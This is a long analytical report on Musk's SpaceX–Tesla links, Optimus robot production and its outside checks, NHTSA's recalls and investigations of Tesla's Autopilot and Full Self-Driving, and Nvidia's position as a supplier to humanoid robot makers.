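Musk has much firmer control of SpaceX than of Tesla. He owned about 20 percent of Tesla in November 2025, according to SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each Tesla share carries one vote, so the other shareholders can outvote him. At SpaceX, special shares give Musk roughly 84 percent of the votes, and a provision prevents the company from firing him, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). Tesla owns less than 1 percent of SpaceX.

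*SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after price disagreements* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued it at $250 billion. xAI develops the Grok language models and had bought the social network X a year earlier. SpaceX's accounts treat both purchases as deals "between entities under common control". The takeover gave xAI a parent company that could pay for its losses. In 2025 the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, while SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

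Terafab, a planned chip plant that Musk announced in March 2026, would connect Tesla and SpaceX more closely. S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026) describes two facilities, one making chips for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots and the other making chips for SpaceX's planned data centres in orbit. Intel joined the project in April. Deutscher reports that Terafab will use an Intel manufacturing process and will make processors, make memory and package chips, which are usually done in separate plants.

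The legal commitments are much weaker than the announcement. SpaceX told investors that it had agreed only "a general framework" with Tesla, and that the two still had to negotiate timelines, milestones and spending. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) also quotes a warning that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project. SpaceX expects to keep buying much of its computing hardware from outside suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*. Still, S&P Global found that by July Tesla was reporting progress on construction and equipment purchases.

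### What Grok does for Optimus

Buying xAI would matter more for robotics if Grok controlled Optimus, but the companies' documents contain little evidence that it does. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes Grok as the basis of products for consumers and businesses. SpaceX and Tesla are also developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents that operate computers. Hawkins (2026) counted 243 mentions of Grok in the prospectus and one of Optimus. The Optimus mention is probably about chips, since SpaceX lists the robot among the products that Terafab would supply.

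Tesla's cars use Grok as an assistant that talks to the driver, not as the driving system (Tech Times, *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X*, 2026). SpaceX's AI division says its voice model handles millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX (SpaceXSI, *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0*, 2026). A robot could use the same model to talk to people and a different model to move its arms.

A demonstration in December came closer to joining the two. "Groktimus" combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology, according to 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*. It played the video game Diablo 4 in real time by watching the screen, with no robot involved. This required quick reactions to images but not balance or a safe grip, so the demonstration is weak evidence that Grok could run a humanoid.

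Tesla's own model most likely moves Optimus, with Grok handling conversation at most. Payments between the companies also support this reading. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, mostly batteries for its data centres, while its revenue from Tesla was $2 million. In the first four months of 2026 that revenue was $1 million. This seems too little for a model that controls Tesla's most ambitious product, although companies run by the same person might share technology without charging for it. If Tesla's model does move Optimus, Tesla had already combined model and robot before SpaceX bought xAI, and the purchase has so far changed little in robotics.

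### The attempted merger

Musk confirmed on 20 October 2026, during SpaceX's quarterly earnings call, that a merger with Tesla was under discussion. He expected the companies to gain from working together on "super-intelligent software, chip design, the Terafab". *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) also lists robotics among his reasons. He had already made part of this argument in July, when he told an analyst that the companies had "more and more overlap".

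Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, each company appointed a special committee of directors to negotiate without him. Tesla's committee had three members and the other company's had two. On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the committees were making progress but could not guarantee an agreement. Four days later both companies ended the talks.

Tesla said the committees could not agree on terms, "including among other things, with respect to valuation". Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) reports that SpaceX cited "price and other terms" and said it would continue with its stand-alone strategy. Both companies dissolved their committees.

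Valuation was difficult. On the last trading day before the announcement, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. At those prices, SpaceX's owners would have held about 53 percent of the combined company in an all-share merger. But investors and advisers thought Tesla's shareholders would want a premium of at least 20 percent, according to press reports collected by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A 20 percent premium would have valued Tesla at $1.94 trillion and cut the SpaceX owners' share to 48 percent. SpaceX's owners had good reason to refuse it, because analysts expected their company to earn about six times as much as Tesla in 2027, before interest, tax and depreciation.

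The investment bank William Blair suggested that Tesla and SpaceX may have abandoned the merger because they did not expect regulators to approve it, given their work on AI, SpaceX's defence contracts and Tesla's business in China. Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, thought that concerns about corporate governance may have contributed. These are guesses, and neither company cited regulators. Tesla's phrase "among other things" could cover these reasons, but the disagreement over price is enough to explain the outcome.

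Parekh expects Musk to try again in smaller steps, perhaps starting with Optimus or Terafab. This is also speculation, but the companies could combine their robotics work through a joint venture or the sale of one division, without merging everything else.

### How far the robot has got

Tesla can now build Optimus robots faster than it can find useful work for them. In July, it listed its robot production lines in California and Texas as under construction. By October, it had started production on the California line, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). Tesla plans to make a million robots a year on that line and eventually ten million a year on the Texas line.

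Tesla's current output of Optimus robots is far below a million a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, summarises an investigation by the technology news site The Information, which found that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Managers hoped to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Making a million a year would require 20,000 a week, which is fifty times a rate of 400 a week. Musk said in October that reaching 20,000 a week would take at least another year.

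Even a few hundred a week is a lot for this industry. Tesla makes as many humanoids in about a month as Agility Robotics has promised its largest customer over three years. But Agility's customers pay for the work its robots do, while Tesla uses most of its robots for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in Tesla's factories stay in supervised areas and perform specific tasks that engineers have programmed. They cannot reliably handle tasks or situations they have not been prepared for.

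The hardware also needs work. The Information's report describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that cannot maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla intends to sell a later version than the current V3, and that version will have to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability. Musk now expects the first deliveries to other companies in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) names hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles.

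Tesla is building so many robots before it can sell them because it lacks data to train them. Its cars record driving data while their owners use them, but Optimus has no such fleet. Musk's answer is to build the fleet first and have the robots practise a wide range of tasks in what he calls the Optimus Academy. An executive told investors that Optimus first learns from human data and then practises by itself, in simulation and in the real world.

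This makes data a costly advantage to acquire. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development across all its products in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times the operating loss Agility reported for all of 2025. A small company could not easily pay for thousands of robots that mostly produce training data. It is uncertain whether the money buys a better robot, because Tesla has seldom shown Optimus at work. Musk promised a video of it doing unprogrammed tasks within a month or two of the October call.

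The next chip, AI5, should reach Optimus around April 2027, with roughly ten times the computing power of the current AI4. A faster computer would let the robot run a larger model but would not make its hands stronger.

### Who outside could stop Optimus

Tesla still depends on other companies for chip manufacturing, memory and many parts. The table shows whether its current suppliers and two possible future ones meet the three conditions for a checkpoint.

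| Supplier | What it can know | What it can refuse | Its own reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Samsung, which are to make AI5 | Whether the chip matches Tesla's design | Manufacturing, though Tesla could turn to the other | Payment and reputation as a chipmaker |
| Memory makers | Almost nothing about the robot | Memory, which is scarce | Customers who pay more |
| Parts suppliers | How their own part wears and breaks | Parts, some of them hard to replace | Liability for the part, against the hope of huge orders |
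| Intel, if Terafab goes ahead | The chip and how the plant makes it | Its technology and further participation | The return on its own investment |
| SpaceX, if Optimus used Grok | How the model behaves | Access to the model | Reputation, but Musk controls the company |

None of them clearly meets all three conditions. Dolphin Research's summary of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call names both TSMC and Samsung as manufacturers of AI5. Using two manufacturers protects Tesla from a shortage at either one, but it also means neither can stop the robot on its own. Neither company would learn much from making the chip about how Optimus behaves near people.

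Memory makers have more power but even less information. Tesla reduced the memory in AI5 and its successor, AI6, to produce more chips for Optimus, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026). Musk said that this would have a negligible effect on performance. That may be true, and a company that designs its own chips does benefit from being able to adjust them to the memory supply. But a robot maker that bought its computer from Nvidia would have its own reason to test such a claim before accepting the change, whereas at Tesla the engineers who test the chip work for the company that decided to cut the memory.

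With parts, the buyer does most of the checking. Tesla inspects what its suppliers deliver and can reject a weak gearbox or a badly fitting finger. A supplier that noticed its part failing in the robot's hand could warn Tesla or stop delivering, but it would risk losing a customer that plans to build a million robots a year.

Independent buyers are an important check on Digit because they can refuse to let it into their buildings. Optimus also lacks this check, at least until late 2027. However, OSHA, the workplace regulator, can influence the design of Optimus more directly than that of Digit. Tesla both makes Optimus and employs the people around it, so a penalty for an unsafe workplace would fall on the company that can redesign the robot.

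The merger talks provide some evidence that common control has limits. Two groups of directors, with their own advisers and without Musk present, rejected a deal that he wanted. Conflict-of-interest rules made them independent, and their task was to protect shareholders from a bad price. A decision to release a robot with weak hands would not automatically trigger the same procedure, because Musk would not be on both sides of a transaction. If Tesla bought a robot model from SpaceX, directors might well examine the price, but they would have less reason to examine whether the model was safe.

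### Can Tesla shut out other robot makers?

Tesla cannot practise input foreclosure with its chips and robot model, because it has never supplied them to rivals such as Figure or Agility, which already use other suppliers or build their own. If Optimus succeeds, these rivals may lose customers to a cheaper or better robot, which would be ordinary competition.

Customer foreclosure is also unlikely for now. Tesla designs its own on-board computer, so Nvidia loses a potential buyer, but most other humanoid makers still buy Nvidia's. If Tesla came to make most of the world's humanoids, an independent supplier of chips or robot models might have too few customers to cover its development costs.

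Terafab could affect rivals more directly. If the plant reserved scarce manufacturing equipment or Intel's best process for Musk's companies, other chip designers might have to pay more. The plant could equally relieve a shortage by adding capacity and freeing space at TSMC and Samsung. The outcome depends on contracts that Tesla, SpaceX and Intel have yet to sign. An authority could more easily secure other customers' access to Intel's process before the plant is running.

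Grok is the input that Musk's companies do sell to others. Suppose a rival robot maker built its product on Grok. SpaceX might then be tempted to withdraw the model to help Optimus. For a merged firm the earlier test applies, D × r > u, which weighs the profit on the robot sales it would win against the profit on the model sales it would lose. But Musk does not own all of either company. Let a be his share of the profits of the company that gains from the refusal, and b his share in the company that loses. Refusal benefits him when

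a × D × r > b × u

This example uses the invented margins from earlier, $15,000 on a robot and $6,000 on a model, and assumes that Musk receives 20 percent of Tesla's profits and 40 percent of SpaceX's. The 40 percent is also invented, because his share of SpaceX's votes is not his share of its profits. Under common control, Musk would gain from refusing to supply a rival only if more than 80 percent of the rival's buyers switched to Tesla, compared with 40 percent for a merged firm. The threshold is higher because SpaceX would bear the lost model profits, and he receives a larger share of SpaceX's profits than of Tesla's. Keeping the companies separate therefore makes this kind of foreclosure less attractive.

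The same arithmetic gives the opposite result when Tesla bears the cost. Tesla sells large batteries to data centres, including SpaceX's, which bought $626 million of them in the first nine months of 2026. If Tesla refused to sell them to an AI developer that competes with Grok, SpaceX would benefit. With the same margins and ownership shares, Musk would gain if as few as 20 percent of that developer's customers switched to Grok. There is no sign that Tesla has done this, and AI developers can buy batteries elsewhere. But common control can create a reason to foreclose a competitor that neither company would have alone, and in this example a merger would have doubled the share of customers needed to make the refusal profitable.

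Tesla's other shareholders would be the first to lose from such a decision, because they would bear about 80 percent of the cost and Tesla owns less than 1 percent of SpaceX. SpaceX assures its investors that its agreements with Tesla are "no less favorable to SpaceX" than what unrelated companies could get. That standard protects SpaceX from paying too much, but it also allows a price that is too low for Tesla. According to Electrek, SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own businesses that compete with SpaceX. Shareholders of both companies therefore depend heavily on independent directors, who act when the companies trade with each other. Those directors have no duty to protect a rival robot maker.

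### What the government can still threaten

SpaceX is hard for the American government to replace. In 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security launch programme and flew all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. SpaceX also depends on the government, which accounts for about a fifth of its business, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. But SpaceX could survive losing that revenue more easily than the government could find another company to launch its satellites next year.

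This matters for Optimus only if Musk's importance in one field makes officials more cautious in another. A dispute with Tesla could reach people in government who need Musk's cooperation elsewhere, and they might press for a mild settlement. However, a workplace inspector who wants to stop a robot does not need permission from the officials who buy rocket launches, and there is no evidence that SpaceX's contracts have influenced any decision about Optimus.

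A merger would have made this worse, because a large fine on the combined company, or a ban on government contracts with it, would have hit the main supplier of national security launches. As long as Tesla is separate, an authority can fine it or halt its robot production without touching SpaceX's finances. Tesla's large factory in Shanghai also gives the Chinese government some leverage over Musk. TechSpot expected the merger to raise national security concerns in both Washington and Beijing.

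## Mobileye's break with Tesla and the supervision of its driving software

Until 2016, Tesla bought the vision system for Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, from the Israeli company Mobileye. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Mobileye was better placed to stop an unsafe product than any supplier of Tesla's Optimus robot is now. Tesla now controls the chip and the model as well as the car and the driving data, so its cars provide the longest record of how a regulator deals with a firm that controls all four.

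### Why Mobileye left

In May 2016 a Tesla with Mobileye's EyeQ3 technology was in a fatal crash in Florida. On 26 July Mobileye announced that it would stop working with Tesla once their contract ended. Elon Musk called the split inevitable, but *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (Korosec, 2016) reports that seven months earlier he had insisted Tesla would keep using Mobileye's technology.

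The companies gave different reasons for the break. Tesla first said that Mobileye could not keep pace with its product changes. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". According to Globes' *Mobileye chairman slams Tesla on safety*, Shashua said that Autopilot was not designed for every crash situation and that Tesla boasted of its abilities while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Fortune (2016) reports that Shashua also worried that the association with Tesla would hurt Mobileye. According to Consumerist, Tesla replied that Mobileye was unhappy to learn that Tesla planned to make some Autopilot components itself.

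Both accounts may be true. Mobileye largely met the conditions for a checkpoint. It knew what its chip could recognise, it could refuse to sell Tesla the next one, and it had other carmakers as customers, who might think less of it after a Tesla crash. But it used its power sparingly. eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash* quotes Shashua telling investors in July that Mobileye would keep supporting the existing Autopilot, including a "significant upgrade of several functions". Cars already on the road kept their vision system, and Tesla lost access only to later chips, which it said it was already planning to do without, at least in part.

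Mobileye had a defensible reason to keep supporting Tesla's existing cars, because it had a contract to honour and cutting off support might have made them more dangerous. Still, the timing suggests that business mattered at least as much as safety. Mobileye made its safety complaint seven weeks after announcing the split, when it had little left to lose by offending Tesla. Its departure didn't stop any cars or delay any products, so it served mainly as a warning. The warning had some value, since a Tesla engineer who voiced the same doubts in an interview would have risked dismissal.

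Tesla then took over the vision system in steps. In late 2016 it began fitting cars with an Nvidia computer that ran Tesla's own vision software, and in 2019 it switched to a chip of its own design. In mid-2021 it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Cameras work poorly in glare and fog, so Tesla wrote software to detect when visibility had worsened and warn the driver. By then no outside company had its own product and reputation at stake in how well the car detected its surroundings, as Mobileye had in 2016.

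### What the road safety regulator can demand

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve them before sale. If NHTSA later suspects a defect, it can demand documents and data, and it can require a recall, which obliges the manufacturer to fix the defect at its own expense.

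The fines for ignoring a demand for information are small for a company of Tesla's size. In 2025 they were at most $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that ceiling. Tesla spent more than $139 million on research and development in five days of the third quarter of 2026. A recall is a more serious threat, because it can force a change to the product.

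In 2021 NHTSA also ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a company whose car has a system like Autopilot must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, that an airbag opened, or that the car hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. This applies only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, a window that allows for drivers who may see trouble coming and take over just before the impact.

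An allegation is enough to trigger the duty to report, even if the company was not at fault. NHTSA relaxed other parts of the order in 2025. Previously, several companies had to report the same crash, such as the carmaker and the supplier of the driving system. Now a second company has to report only if it has different information. This saves paperwork, but the duplicate reports also let NHTSA compare accounts of the same crash. When a Tesla was running Tesla's own software, only one manufacturer ever had to report.

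### Two million cars recalled by remote update

NHTSA spent more than two years investigating crashes with Autopilot on, including some into stationary emergency vehicles. In October 2023 the agency began meeting with Tesla about its concerns, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of just over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings when it filed the recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

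Tesla sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes, including larger warning text on some models and closer monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on. Tesla also tightened the attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from motorways, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

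The fifth change dealt with confusion about whether Autopilot was still steering. Nudging the wheel could switch off Autopilot's steering but leave the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Under a new setting, the nudge switched off both, and the car slowed noticeably.

The update had reached 98.8 percent of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It would be hard to reach that share with a recall that depends on owners making an appointment.

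When NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024, it opened a new one into whether the fix had worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver accidentally nudged the wheel, which switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The new setting should have prevented this, but Tesla had left it off by default on cars already in use, and drivers could change it even while driving. When NHTSA's own test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it found that the update had not changed when the warnings began.

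Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with", as quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The test result and the optional setting support this view. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because there might have been more without the update. To find out, NHTSA needed the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the fix, and it asked Tesla for those figures week by week because only Tesla had them.

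Remote updates also make it harder to tell what a recall fix consists of. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks. It also sent out updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, which NHTSA had raised earlier. These updates may well have made the cars safer. But a recall puts a fix on the public record, whereas Tesla can alter or withdraw an ordinary update as it likes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the recall fix.

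NHTSA has also doubted a remote fix by Waymo, Google's sister company. In November 2026 the agency opened a similar inquiry into software that Waymo had sent to its driverless taxis to make them obey the rules around school buses, according to CBT News. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles turns and junctions in cities. The version Tesla sells to car owners still requires a driver to supervise. The most advanced inquiry into FSD concerns its performance when its cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla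 is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows how heavily the agency relied on Tesla in this case. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 2024, and began work on better detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the new software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which led NHTSA to suspect there were more.

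In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on, for instance by running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that 2.9 million cars have had the software. By December the agency knew of 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports from Tesla, according to Asianet Newsable. So most of the evidence that started this case came from outside the company.

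NHTSA then asked Tesla to search its own records. In January 2026 Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to analyse only about ten incidents a week in the detail NHTSA wanted. If 200 of the records were relevant, the analysis would take 20 weeks. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's complaint that it had to answer three large requests in quick succession. The agency gave it five more weeks, though Tesla decides how many people to assign to this work.

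One of those three requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), was about the crash reports themselves. It lists more than 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash, including one for a crash that is also part of the visibility inquiry. NHTSA had also heard of crashes that customers had described to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, so a report filed months after a crash does not prove a violation. Early information suggested that faulty communication modules in the cars had caused some of the delays.

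In April 2026 NHTSA ended an inquiry into Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner use a phone to summon a parked car, because the incidents were few and minor. Tesla had meanwhile improved the feature through several updates, according to Carrier Management (2026).

In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. There have been nearly 50 special investigations of this kind into Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). By October the agency was also reviewing a petition over claims that Tesla's Robotaxis, which number about 1,000, speed in school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

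### What only Tesla knows

The table shows who supplied the main evidence in these cases and how much of it the public can see.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | Tesla; NHTSA compares them with complaints, police reports and the press | Monthly data, without the details Tesla calls confidential |
| Miles driven with the software on | Tesla alone | What Tesla chooses to publish |
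| Warnings to the driver before a crash | Mostly Tesla's logs | Little |
| Whether an update would have helped | Tesla's own analysis | NHTSA's brief summary |
| When Autopilot's warnings begin | NHTSA's test centre | A short account of early tests |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | Mostly owners | Complaints and press reports |

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA about this imbalance. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) says that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA limits what companies can claim as confidential and can reject a claim, but federal law prevents it from releasing information that qualifies.

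The senators also object to the statistics Tesla uses to advertise FSD. Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with national figures for crashes after which a car had to be towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks modern safety features. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash may appear in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

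The senators are critics of Tesla and draw heavily on a Reuters investigation and on Koopman. But their objections concern methods that anyone can check, and each choice they criticize makes FSD look safer. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's automatic records. Tesla's published figures therefore cannot settle whether FSD is safer than a human driver, though these problems don't show that it is more dangerous.

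NHTSA could collect better figures but has chosen not to do so routinely. In May 2026 it told commenters that the crash reports are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, so it does not require mileage with them. It also rejected independent verification, saying it would delay reports and add to their cost. These choices are reasonable for an early warning system. NHTSA can still demand mileage once it opens an investigation, but until then nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

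### Is one responsible firm easier to supervise?

An integrated firm cannot blame a supplier for problems with its system. After the Florida crash in 2016, Mobileye criticised how Tesla used and advertised the technology, and Tesla criticised Mobileye's pace of development. A regulator that wanted a change would have had to work out which company could make it. In 2023 NHTSA negotiated only with Tesla, for eight weeks, and Tesla could change the steering controls, warnings and driver monitoring in the same update. With separate suppliers, each change might have needed another firm's consent, and a supplier that no longer wanted to support an old chip might have refused.

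An integrated firm can also correct its whole fleet at once and keep all the records in one place. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of every model, with and without the recall fix. A carmaker that bought its driving software elsewhere might have to assemble those figures from several companies, each with its own data format and legal department.

These advantages are real, but most do not require one firm to make everything. Fleet-wide correction depends on a remote connection, which a carmaker can have even if it buys the chip and the model. Responsibility depends on the law. American law treats driving software as vehicle equipment and lets NHTSA demand reports from any person, so the agency can question a supplier as well as the carmaker. It can also hold the carmaker responsible for the finished car. Integration mainly adds speed, because one firm can design a fix without negotiating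 with others.

The connection Tesla used to correct two million cars could send them a faulty update just as quickly, and only Tesla's engineers would have tested it. A separate supplier might delay an urgent fix, but it might also notice that the fix did not work.

The greater drawback is that regulators depend on the firm's own data. When Tesla reports late, searches its records slowly or says that its labels are incomplete, NHTSA has no second company with similar records. Mobileye could at least have told the agency what its chip could recognise. Having one responsible firm makes it easier to get a known defect corrected, but harder to discover the defect in the first place. Regulators could keep much of the benefit of dealing with one firm if they routinely collected mileage, software versions and crash logs.

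### Powers that stop at the road

Owners, other drivers and journalists supplied most of the early evidence about whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software obeyed traffic laws, because cars drive in public. Fewer people see what a humanoid robot does in a warehouse or a kitchen, and its regulators have weaker tools.

OSHA is the main authority in workplaces. Employers must report a worker's death to it within eight hours and an injury that hospitalizes a worker within 24. But OSHA cannot order a manufacturer to recall a robot. Employers also do not have to report which software the robot was running or whether the manufacturer had recently changed it.

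The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees products used in homes and can order recalls of dangerous ones. Companies must tell it about serious hazards they discover, so the manufacturer first judges whether an injury reveals one. NHTSA's crash order leaves less room for judgement, because companies must report a crash that sends someone to hospital, whatever the cause. No comparable standing order appears to cover humanoid robots in either setting.

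If a faulty update went to 1,000 rented robots and injured six workers at six companies in different states, OSHA would receive six reports from six employers. An official would have to notice that the robots had the same new software. If the robots were cars, one manufacturer would have to report all six injuries to the same agency, each within five days of learning of it.

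## Nvidia: a chip supplier that also makes robot models

Nvidia sells on-board computers to most of the humanoid industry and publishes models that any robot maker can download, whereas Tesla keeps its chip and robot model for its own machines. Nvidia has no humanoid of its own in factories or homes, so it has little reason at present to want its customers to fail. The concern is instead that these customers can't easily switch to another supplier.

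### From the simulator to the robot

Nvidia has a product for each stage of developing a robot's software. A developer trains the model on Nvidia's data-centre chips and lets it practise in Isaac Sim, the simulator that Agility used for its robot Digit. Cosmos, a family of "world models", generates video of how a scene might change, to supplement scarce recordings of real robots. GR00T is a ready-made robot model that developers can adapt with their own recordings. The finished model runs on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's latest on-board computer for humanoids.

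*Nvidia deepens humanoid robotics role with Unitree and Cosmos 3* (Li, 2026) describes how Nvidia added a robot body to its chips and models in June 2026. The H2 Plus combines a nearly six-foot humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree with hands from the Singaporean company Sharpa and Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer and GR00T models. According to *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (China Daily, 2026), the intended buyers are researchers at institutions such as Stanford University. Nvidia presents the H2 Plus as a reference design, a working example that other developers can build on.

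As NVIDIA emphasises, developers can use the whole platform or only parts of it, but some parts leave them more freedom than others.

| Product | What others can do with it | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips | Use it free of charge, but not on other companies' chips | Nvidia |
| Isaac Sim | Use it and modify much of the code | An Nvidia graphics chip |
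| Cosmos | Download and adapt the models | Nvidia has tuned it for its own chips |
| GR00T | Download and adapt it, on terms that vary by version | Nvidia has tuned it for its own chips, but developers can move it |
| Jetson Thor | Buy it | It is Nvidia hardware |

The freedom to use GR00T can change from one version to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier* reported in March 2026 that the model came under a research and non-commercial licence, which would rule out using it in a robot for sale. A version with a more permissive, open licence removes that obstacle for anyone who has downloaded it. But Nvidia has no obligation to release the next version on the same terms, and that version may matter more than the current one to a robot maker that relies on regular improvements.

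### How much of the market Nvidia has

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated in October 2026 that Nvidia had 61 percent of the market for AI accelerators (the chips that run AI models) in humanoid robots. Tesla had 5 percent, according to Edaily's *엔비디아 61% vs 테슬라 5%…로봇용 AI칩 시장 격차 뚜렷* (2026). Counterpoint expects more companies to enter the market as it grows, including the chipmaker Qualcomm and robot makers with their own chips.

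Other estimates are higher because they count different things. *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026) forecasts shares for AI robots in general in 2026, with Nvidia at 69 percent, Intel at 11 percent, Qualcomm at 5 percent and AMD at 2 percent. The research firm ABI put Nvidia's share of humanoids at more than 80 percent, but according to Humanoid Guide's *Nvidia humanoid platform powers over 80% of humanoids*, this includes robots whose makers only trained them with Nvidia's software. A humanoid with a Qualcomm computer would count if it had been trained in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator. If the estimates are otherwise comparable, Nvidia's software is more widely used than its on-board computers.

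None of these shares is very secure, because the market is so small. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. One Chinese company, AGIBOT, made about 9,700 of them. If AGIBOT alone switched computers, the shares could be quite different a year later.

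### Three ways Nvidia could shut out rivals

Nvidia could use its position to weaken a robot maker or a rival chipmaker. It could hold back scarce chips, make its software work only with its own hardware, or favour robot makers it has invested in.

Nvidia would probably do limited damage by withholding training chips. Robot models are much smaller than the largest language models, so their developers need fewer chips and can rent them from cloud companies. The on-board computer is harder to replace because it has to be inside the robot. If Nvidia refused to supply it, the robot maker would have to stop production until it had redesigned its electronics and adapted its software to another chip.

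Nvidia could hardly blame such a refusal on a general shortage. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), the investment firm AdValorem's summary of figures from the research company IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips to China alone in the first half of 2026. That is about 31 times the number of humanoids that all makers shipped worldwide. Data-centre chips and robot chips are different, but they compete for some of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, and robots need very little of either. The same comparison shows how weak robot makers are as customers. If capacity ran short, Nvidia could serve its data-centre customers first for purely commercial reasons, and a small robot maker would suffer as much as if Nvidia had meant to harm it.

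The link between software and hardware is a more serious concern. A developer becomes more technically dependent on Nvidia as it writes more code with CUDA and tunes its model for Nvidia's chips. Competition lawyers use the term "tying" when a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another, but Nvidia doesn't require anyone who downloads GR00T to buy a Jetson Thor.

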